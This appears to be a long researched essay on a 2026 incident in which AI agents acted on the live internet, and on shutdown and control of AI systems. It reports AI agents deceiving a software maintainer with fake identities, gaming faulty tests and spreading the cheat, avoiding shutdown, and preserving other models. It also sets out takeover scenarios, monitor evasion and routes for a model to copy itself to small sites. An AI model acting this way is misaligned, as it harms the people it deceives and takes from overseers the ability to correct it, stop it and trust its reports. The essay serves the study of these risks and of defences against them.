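The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own July test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute also switched off some safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

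In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI knows of no resulting harm, but it told Out-Law that it had never seen unprompted "deception of this severity" directed at a real person. AISI could not say at first when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

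AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, partly answers this question. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When AISI asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is strong evidence of recklessness, since the model could recognise the harm and attacked anyway. The model's deception does not by itself show that it had an aim of its own, because the deception served the assigned task.

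### Cheating that spreads, and problems that nobody reports

In OpenAI's case, agents influenced one another, and such influence is hard to study after the fact. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated the effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

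Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Tests of single agents can therefore badly underestimate how often agents will cheat in teams. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 69% chance that at least one will, and if the check accepts that cheat, most of the agents who see it may cheat too.

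Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and nearly every cheat in the record was labeled "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works, so owners have reason to remove bad examples from shared records as well as mark them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once a check had accepted the cheat. In teams, 82%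 of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Cheating carried over to new problems to some extent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents given only written notes, 39% cheated, so restarting agents between jobs may help. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating driven by an aim of the agents' own should have persisted more, so the experiments mainly support recklessness as the explanation, and other agents' behaviour can trigger it.

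Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Groups of agents might also let obvious errors through. When several agents can see the same fault, each may leave it for another to report, as people sometimes do when nobody is in charge. A utility that adds a second agent to check the first should therefore make one of them clearly responsible for reporting faults.

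### METR's judgement that the risk was probably low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. It also considers it very unlikely that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found.

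In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

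This judgement mostly concerns independent aims, the hardest of the three sources to rule out because a capable system might hide them. Finding none in four incidents is reassuring only if the investigators would have recognised them. Laboratory tests of whether models resist being switched off can help reveal aims that investigators might miss. Limited capability does not protect against error, since a weaker model may make more mistakes.

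The limit may not last, either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, this time from the automation of AI research. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### A warning of takeover, or ordinary bad security?

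Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, gave a much more alarming personal interpretation. Six months earlier, a typical known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual runs. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

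Cotra thinks that within six months of the incident report, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then compromise the monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research as staff hand over more of the work. If governments and armed forces depended on the same systems by then, the agents could seize power over them too. Cotra concedes that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer.

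Security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees the same events as a familiar operational failure. OpenAI had given supposedly isolated agents a shared service connected to the internet, and its staff let the test continue after the June alert. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the companies' incidents had different causes but all involved a lack of monitoring.

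Horatau has the better explanation of how the agents got out. But the security failures do not explain why 700 agents joined an attack that none of their tasks called for, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra's forecast, however, goes beyond the current evidence. The July agents were trying to pass a test, whereas a hidden operation that recruited later models would need an aim that survived the end of the task. The closest case came on 19 July, when a different OpenAI model, in a separate run, found and used access keys left behind by the earlier agents. This shows that one group's gains can pass to the next, but not that the two shared a purpose.

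The choice between these readings matters more for a power grid than for a laboratory. A laboratory can seal off its tests, and after July it has good reason to. A grid operator cannot seal an agent off from the grid it runs, so safety depends more on how the agent behaves. The operator can test this on a simulated copy of the network by giving the agent a switching task that has no safe solution and a clear way to report this. An agent that reports the problem has passed one useful test. If it instead tries to get permissions it was never given, the operator should not give it the real controls. The operator should then repeat the test with several agents sharing a record, and again with a task that they can solve. If agents kept collecting access they no longer needed, that would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's reading than anything that happened in July.

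## Making a system accept being switched off

An agent that breaks into another company to finish a task might also ignore an order to stop, even if it has no wish to survive. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes a drive toward self-protection that would arise in AI systems simply because they have goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point by saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) uses the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off.

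Wiener's bottle factory shows how little it takes for a system to resist being switched off. Suppose the factory's controller has another million bottles to make for an order, and there is a 10% chance that the owner will shut it down before it makes any of them. The risk of shutdown reduces expected output by 100,000 bottles. If locking the owner out would reduce output by only 500 bottles, a controller whose only goal is to make bottles will do it. Once the order is complete, being switched off no longer reduces output, so the same controller has no reason to resist.

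The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that real systems may have more than one goal, and that staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. He adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of a system's own goals, so it takes further assumptions to show that a system would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. Omohundro's argument therefore establishes an incentive to stay on, but not how strong that incentive is compared with everything else developers have trained into a system.

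### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, examines when a machine would have a positive reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, a machine considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

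The action has a value U to the person, which may be negative. The machine is trying to maximise this value but does not know exactly what it is. Being off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the choices are worth:

- acting: E[U], the average value of the action
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)], because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad

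Deferring is never worse than the other two, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Then:

acting = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

deferring = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The machine gains 2 points by leaving the switch alone, which is exactly the average harm the person prevents. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, both for good actions and for bad ones:

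deferring = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This falls below 7 when *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Above that value, a machine whose only goal is to serve the person's interests does better by bypassing the person.

The threshold depends heavily on how sure the machine is. The table keeps the same two payoffs and varies only the machine's estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful.

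| Estimated chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which acting looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

The machine therefore has an incentive to defer only if it is uncertain enough and its supervisor is competent. An overconfident machine may act on its own when deferring would be better. If the true chance of harm is 10% but the machine estimates 1%, it will bypass a supervisor who errs 5% of the time, even though deferring is worth 8.45 and acting only 7. A supervisor who approves everything also gives the machine no reason to defer, because deferring is then worth the same as acting. In this model, the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted would weaken both the supervision and the machine's reason to accept it.

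A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err more often when little is at stake, so their mistakes do less harm. They also accepted that a machine should sometimes ignore the switch, as when a self-driving car's only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Designers can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose, and the more actions it had to choose from, the less useful it would be.

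The game also assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere and then decide for itself. A more fundamental assumption is that the machine is trying to serve the person. Nobody knows how to confirm that a trained language model has that aim, so the result is more useful for guiding designers than for predicting how present systems will behave.

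### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a system accept being switched off. They imagined a machine that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The machine is uncertain about the facts, but not about the mistaken rule its programmers gave it for interpreting them.

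A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or switch it off and does not work against them. Soares and colleagues say such a system must at least tolerate correction, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and ensure that any new systems it creates are also corrigible. They tried to write a goal that would give a machine with a shutdown button these properties.

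The obvious method is to give the machine points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose carrying on normally earns 10 points. If shutting down earns 4, the machine gains 6 by stopping people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15, the machine gains 5 by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

*Utility indifference*, a method that Stuart Armstrong devised, tries to balance the two exactly. When someone presses the button, the machine receives compensation equal to whatever it would have expected to earn otherwise. It then has no reason to pay anything to change the chance of a press, but two problems remain:

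- *It does not preserve the switch.* Suppose the machine writes software to control heavy construction equipment. It would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make that equipment obey a stop command. An AI agent that launches other agents would have the same problem.
- *It rewards the machine for avoiding bad news.* Suppose the machine earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation rises to 10, and the machine expects 10 points whatever happens.

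They argued that penalizing the machine for deception or for blocking the button does not help much, because it still has a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. "Shut down" is also hard to define. A machine in the middle of a building project might endanger people nearby if it dropped all its equipment at once, but dismantling everything safely could keep parts of it running for days. A grid agent halfway through a switching sequence would raise the same question, so its owner has to define a safe stopping state for each stage of the work.

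### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Systems that learn by trial and error pose a simpler problem, since they can learn to avoid being switched off without understanding what a switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and staff then shut the robot down and carry it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where it isn't interrupted.

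Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, not as part of the task. A *safely interruptible* agent eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some methods already have this property. Q-learning judges an action by the best move the agent could make next, so a forced stop does not lower the action's score. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is forced, so it needs a small modification.

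*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that installing a kill switch is easy, but training an agent that does not learn to avoid it is hard. The guarantee that an agent will not learn to avoid interruption applies only in the long run, and only if the agent keeps exploring and is not interrupted too often early on. It does not cover how the agent will behave on a given day. According to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?*, the researchers said it was unclear whether every learning method could be made safe so easily.

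### Training an agent not to mind when it stops

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to pinpoint the difficulty by proving three theorems about agents that satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions of rational choice. The theorems suggest that agents discriminating and patient enough to be useful will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. This is awkward for the owner of a critical function, who wants an agent that plans ahead.

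Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request itself. His dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement, but once he asks the dog to drop it, the dog would rather do that. An agent that cares about what people want could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, much as the machine does in the off-switch game. This is a good reply if training has made the agent care enough about what people want, but Thornley worries that training might not achieve this.

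*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the usual condition that an agent can rank any two options. An agent that is indifferent between stopping now and stopping later will prefer later as soon as that option improves slightly. Thornley would instead train agents to have no preference between being shut down at different times, however good or bad either option becomes, while still preferring better results when the shutdown time is the same. The agent would then behave roughly like a person who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment. That person would have no reason to put effort into living longer, but could still work hard.

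*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown, which lets them choose between a shorter and a longer run. During training, an agent received less reward each time it repeated the same choice, and it could not remember its earlier choices, so the best strategy was to choose at random. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality, which corresponds to choosing one of the two lengths about 79% of the time. Their usefulness, meaning the share of the available coins they collected for the length they had chosen, was 11% to 18% higher than that of agents with ordinary training. A language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and the maximum for usefulness, but its test consisted of multiple-choice questions about such grids. According to an online summary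 of the paper, the trained agents were also less likely to accept a loss in order to influence when shutdown came.

Thorstad points out that an agent can get full marks on that definition of usefulness while collecting less than it could. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the time available, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to take the 4 every time. A perfectly neutral agent takes each half the time and averages 3, yet still receives full marks. If the second coin were worth 100, it would average 51. For a critical function this loss may be acceptable, since an owner who has kept conventional controls ready does not need the agent to protect its own running time. But nobody has yet shown that the training works on an agent able to perform such a function.

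### How often language models carry on

In the best-known experiment on language models, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told each one partway through that moving on to the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Clearer instructions changed the results more for some models than for others.

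| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the original instructions were ambiguous because they gave the models a task to finish without saying that the shutdown mattered more. They report that the models, including o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown clear priority. The models also complied every time when the shutdown was due only after the task. Thorstad adds that the models stopped resisting when they learned that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

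These results are good evidence that the models have no wish to live, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. Like the bottle factory with a completed order, a model that has finished its task loses nothing by stopping. A reader commenting on the same post makes the related point that explicit instructions can fix each case without removing the underlying tendency. Grok 4's 67% also shows that one fairly clear instruction was not enough for every model. Thorstad's other objections still limit what we can conclude from the experiment. It used a single kind of task, in which carrying on did no significant harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

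In another 2026 study, reported by Fortune (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would result in the shutdown of another model, and all seven acted to preserve it. A utility that relies on one agent to report or stop another should test for this behavior separately, because an agent that accepts its own shutdown may not be willing to shut down another agent.

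### When the model can check who gave the order

An agent may also have good reason to ignore a stop order, because the order might be forged. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *ShutdownMod* by letting models verify by digital signature that an order came from their authorised operator. They inserted stop orders, in six wordings, at various points in recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real software developers.

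The table shows the set with the highest rates. The last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the researchers hid forged stop orders in files the agents were reading.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Wrongly obeyed a forged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
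| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance was doubt about who had given the order. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned orders but none of the signed orders it could verify. Without signatures, models that readily obeyed genuine orders also tended to obey forged ones. An attacker could exploit this to switch off an agent on a power grid at the worst moment. An owner who wants reliable shutdown should both train the agent to obey shutdown orders and give it a way to verify them.

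Doubt about whether the order is genuine does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Such cases make up roughly 0.5% of the tests across all three settings. This figure slightly overstates defiance, because some models agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Others gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3 confirmed that one order was genuine but still postponed stopping, saying it had not yet submitted its completed fix. If that was the real reason, this is a mild form of the goal-based resistance that Omohundro described.

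The wording of an order also matters. Without signatures, an order to stop that followed a warning that the agent's budget was nearly used up failed in 21% of tests on one set of tasks and 31% on the other. Some models took it as a reason to hurry. An order from a human overseer failed in only 1% and 3%. In 77% of the failures without signatures, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who waits for a refusal would miss most of them.

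A low rate of ignoring stop orders still matters when there are many agents. About 1,200 agents were in contact during the Hugging Face incident. If each ignored a stop order 0.3% of the time, as GPT-5.6-Sol did here, three or four would keep running.

Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model obeys an order that reaches it. A model that persuaded its operator never to give the order would have scored perfectly. They also tested only goals given to the models as tasks, and goals acquired in training might produce more resistance. Some models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested, although outside AI judges found the developers' sessions about as realistic as genuine ones.

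The method works on any recorded session, so a grid operator could apply it to its own control room logs. If the agent obeyed all of 1,000 stop orders, the 3/*n* rule would show with 95% confidence that it ignores no more than about 0.3% of them under those conditions. The operator should include orders that arrive halfway through a switching sequence, when unfinished work gives the agent the most reason to continue. The operator should also use something outside the agent to confirm that the process has ended, because a model can reply that it is stopping while the software around it keeps running.

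## Cutting the power to a system that no longer obeys

When an agent keeps running after an order to stop, people need a way to stop it that does not depend on its cooperation. They can turn off the electricity, as Turing mentioned in 1951, but this is usually the last option to try. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, lists six responses in order of escalation and puts cutting the grid supply last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

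| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect the problem | The developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its access | The developer or cloud provider | It holds passwords, keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
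| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force other companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and data centre operators | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

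The first three rungs have all shown weaknesses in practice. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 in all ten trials. If each trial had carried an independent 50% chance of detection, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten. Running the same monitor again therefore adds little protection against the attacks it tends to miss.

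Operators can revoke only the access they know about. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials (its passwords and keys) and can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account. But agents can collect credentials of their own, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Shutting down a model also requires a complete list of its copies, and OpenAI at first missed one version even though every copy was on the company's own computers.

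From the fourth rung up, the developer depends on other companies. A data centre may have network connections from several carriers, and a single one left open may be enough for the AI to keep communicating with the outside. Cutting them all leaves the computers on, so investigators can examine the contents of their memory, which a power cut would erase.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier rungs might all fail. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues argue that the rungs could all fail without any coincidence. This assumes the system is trying to defeat its supervisors. The agents in the July incident mostly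 were not, and OpenAI stopped them at the third rung.

### An agent in a leased data centre

In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more interested in a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable computers. In their hypothetical example, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space and power. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its computers, so the developer cannot shut it down.

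Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a full list of what to revoke. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

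Most of this is ordinary business practice or has a precedent. Firms already license models and rent computers, and the July agents broke into other companies' systems and falsified records. The least familiar part is an agent deceiving its human supervisors consistently for weeks.

The building's operator is now in the best position to act, because it can switch off the firm's racks and leave the other tenants running. But it knows the firm only as a customer that pays its bills. It may want a court order before it cuts off a tenant on somebody else's word, and that takes time. If officials go to the utility instead, they cut grid power to every tenant in the building, and the building's backup generators start.

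Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's computers, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly, but the physical obstacles would remain even if the law changed.

### What keeps the computers running

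Data centres are designed to keep running when they lose grid power. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual arrangement in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. An uninterruptible power supply sits between the grid and the computers and switches to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. The batteries last long enough for a generator to start and take over. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries to keep electricity flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

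| Source of power | How long it can last | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Indefinitely | Open the utility's circuit breaker |
| Batteries or flywheel | Seconds or minutes | Wait, if no generator can start |
| Diesel generators | Hours or days, and longer with deliveries | Shut them down at the site or stop the deliveries |
| Gas turbines or fuel cells at the site | As long as gas arrives | Shut them down or close the gas supply |

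Shutting down the facility itself is physically a much more reliable response than cutting its grid supply. The utility's breaker is upstream of the batteries and generators, so opening it triggers the equipment that keeps the computers on. A breaker between the batteries and the servers cuts off every source at once. The building's staff can normally reach that breaker, while the utility cannot.

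Some companies also prepare to lose a whole site. *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, reports that Meta has cut the power to large groups of its own computers to test its batteries and its ability to recover. If a service restarts automatically in another data centre when the first one fails, even a complete power cut at the first will not stop it.

### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

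Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and twice in recent years their backup power has worked well when a single power line was damaged. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

About 1,500 MW of data centre load then left the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that about 60 data centres were involved. NERC found that the data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power, and that the utility's equipment disconnected none of the load. Many of these controls count voltage drops and typically switch after three within a minute. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left at that point. It stayed off the grid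 for hours because people had to reconnect it by hand.

A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts its size at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event so far began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when part of a conductor pulled out of its fitting. Dominion, the local utility, recorded an initial loss of 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the grid voltage, which prompted another 1,099 MW of data centres to switch to backup power. Together, these figures slightly exceed the total of about 3,800 MW that PJM and Dominion both give. An earlier estimate in Henry's *Large Load Risk* was roughly 3,000 MW. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, according to the slides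 accompanying Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

These events are a reason to doubt that cutting grid power would stop an AI. A deliberate cut by the utility would register on a data centre's equipment much like a fault, and dozens of sites handled the faults automatically. But the events lasted hours at most and nobody was trying to stop the generators, so they provide little evidence of whether the sites could run for days or withstand such an attempt.

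The events also show that cutting off many sites at once would endanger the grid. PJM's total load was nearly 100,000 MW when the July 2026 event began, so losing a single 100 MW site, about 0.1% of that load, would barely affect the grid. The data centres in Loudoun County alone can draw about 4,250 MW, more than PJM lost that morning. An official who wanted to disconnect them all would have to do it in stages, and the resulting rise in voltage might push other data centres onto backup power.

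PJM already has a procedure for moving large customers off the grid. On the evening of 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, it warned them to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) notes that the federal government had issued emergency orders covering backup generation, but PJM never had to give the instruction. The procedure could get a data centre off the grid faster than most courts could act, but customers accept it because their computers keep running on their own generators.

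New rules are unlikely to change this. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November NERC and PJM sent the federal energy regulator separate proposals on data centre loads. PJM also wants data centres to stay connected through minor faults, which would prevent accidents like those in Virginia, but a site that met this requirement would still have its batteries and generators.

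### How long the fuel lasts

Without the grid, a site with diesel generators can run until it uses up its fuel. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 37% of that into electricity, so it burns about 0.27 litres for each kWh. For a site that draws 100 MW for 48 hours:

energy = 100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 MWh, or 4.8 GWh

fuel = 4,800,000 kWh × 0.27 litres per kWh ≈ 1.3 million litres

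If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, that is about 43 loads, and the site would need nearly 22 more each day to keep running. Officials who could not enter the building could stop the tankers at the gate. Stopping them would work slowly, but it would be hard to evade as long as the site needed its full power.

If the operator switched off most of the servers and kept 1 MW running, the same 1.3 million litres of fuel would in principle last 4,800 hours, or 200 days. Cooling and the poor efficiency of large generators at low output would shorten this, but the fuel could still last months. A siege is therefore less effective against someone who only wants to keep one system running than against a data centre trying to carry on its normal business.

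Some developers plan data centres that would not depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports a count of 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, that are intended to generate electricity on site. Occam Edge separately counted 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would use on-site generation as their main supply. Both counts consist largely of plans, and the energy investor Jigar Shah expects that much of the off-grid capacity will never be built.

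One of the 12, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre complex, is already very large. Records from Mississippi's regulators showed it running on 60 rented gas turbines with a total capacity of 1,445 MW. Opening a utility's breaker would do little to cut power to a site like that. Someone would have to shut down the turbines or close the gas supply, and perhaps then shut down diesel generators too. A smaller off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel when it lost its turbines for 24 hours in 2026.

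However, on-site plants can be fragile. Occam Edge reports that in one arrangement modelled by the equipment maker Vertiv, the generators' protective equipment would disconnect the load if it changed faster than about 1% a second. Occam Edge also found no project that had published a complete plan for keeping its computers powered through an equipment failure. These plants may be easier to interrupt than their size suggests, but an emergency plan should not rely on that.

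### How little power one copy needs

A large data centre is hard to cut off from electricity but easy to find. A single copy of a model can run at a much smaller site, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous and less visible than those able to produce one.

A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kW. Suppose one copy of a large model needs two such servers, which use 30 kW in total with cooling.

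| | 100 MW site | One copy at 30 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for 48 hours | 4,800,000 kWh | 1,440 kWh |
| Diesel for 48 hours | About 1.3 million litres | About 390 litres |
| How the fuel could arrive | 43 road tankers | Two drums on a pickup truck |
| Copies it could run | About 3,300 | 1 |

Many small commercial buildings could supply 30 kW, and so could a generator on a trailer. Official registers would be little help in finding such a place, because under the draft rules that Wharton presented in August 2026, NERC would require registration only of data centres that draw at least 50 MW and connect at high voltage. A site just below that threshold could run more than 1,600 copies.

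Cutting power at the large site would still reduce the AI from 3,300 copies to one, which would greatly limit how much work it could do, how many victims it could attack at once and how quickly it could adapt. The cut would give people time to look for the surviving copy, which could spread again if it found more computers.

The AI also has to get to the second site. If its model is a file of one terabyte, copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours, and at 10 gigabits a second it takes about 13 minutes. Cutting the power prevents the escape only if:

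time to copy > time to detect + time to decide + time to cut

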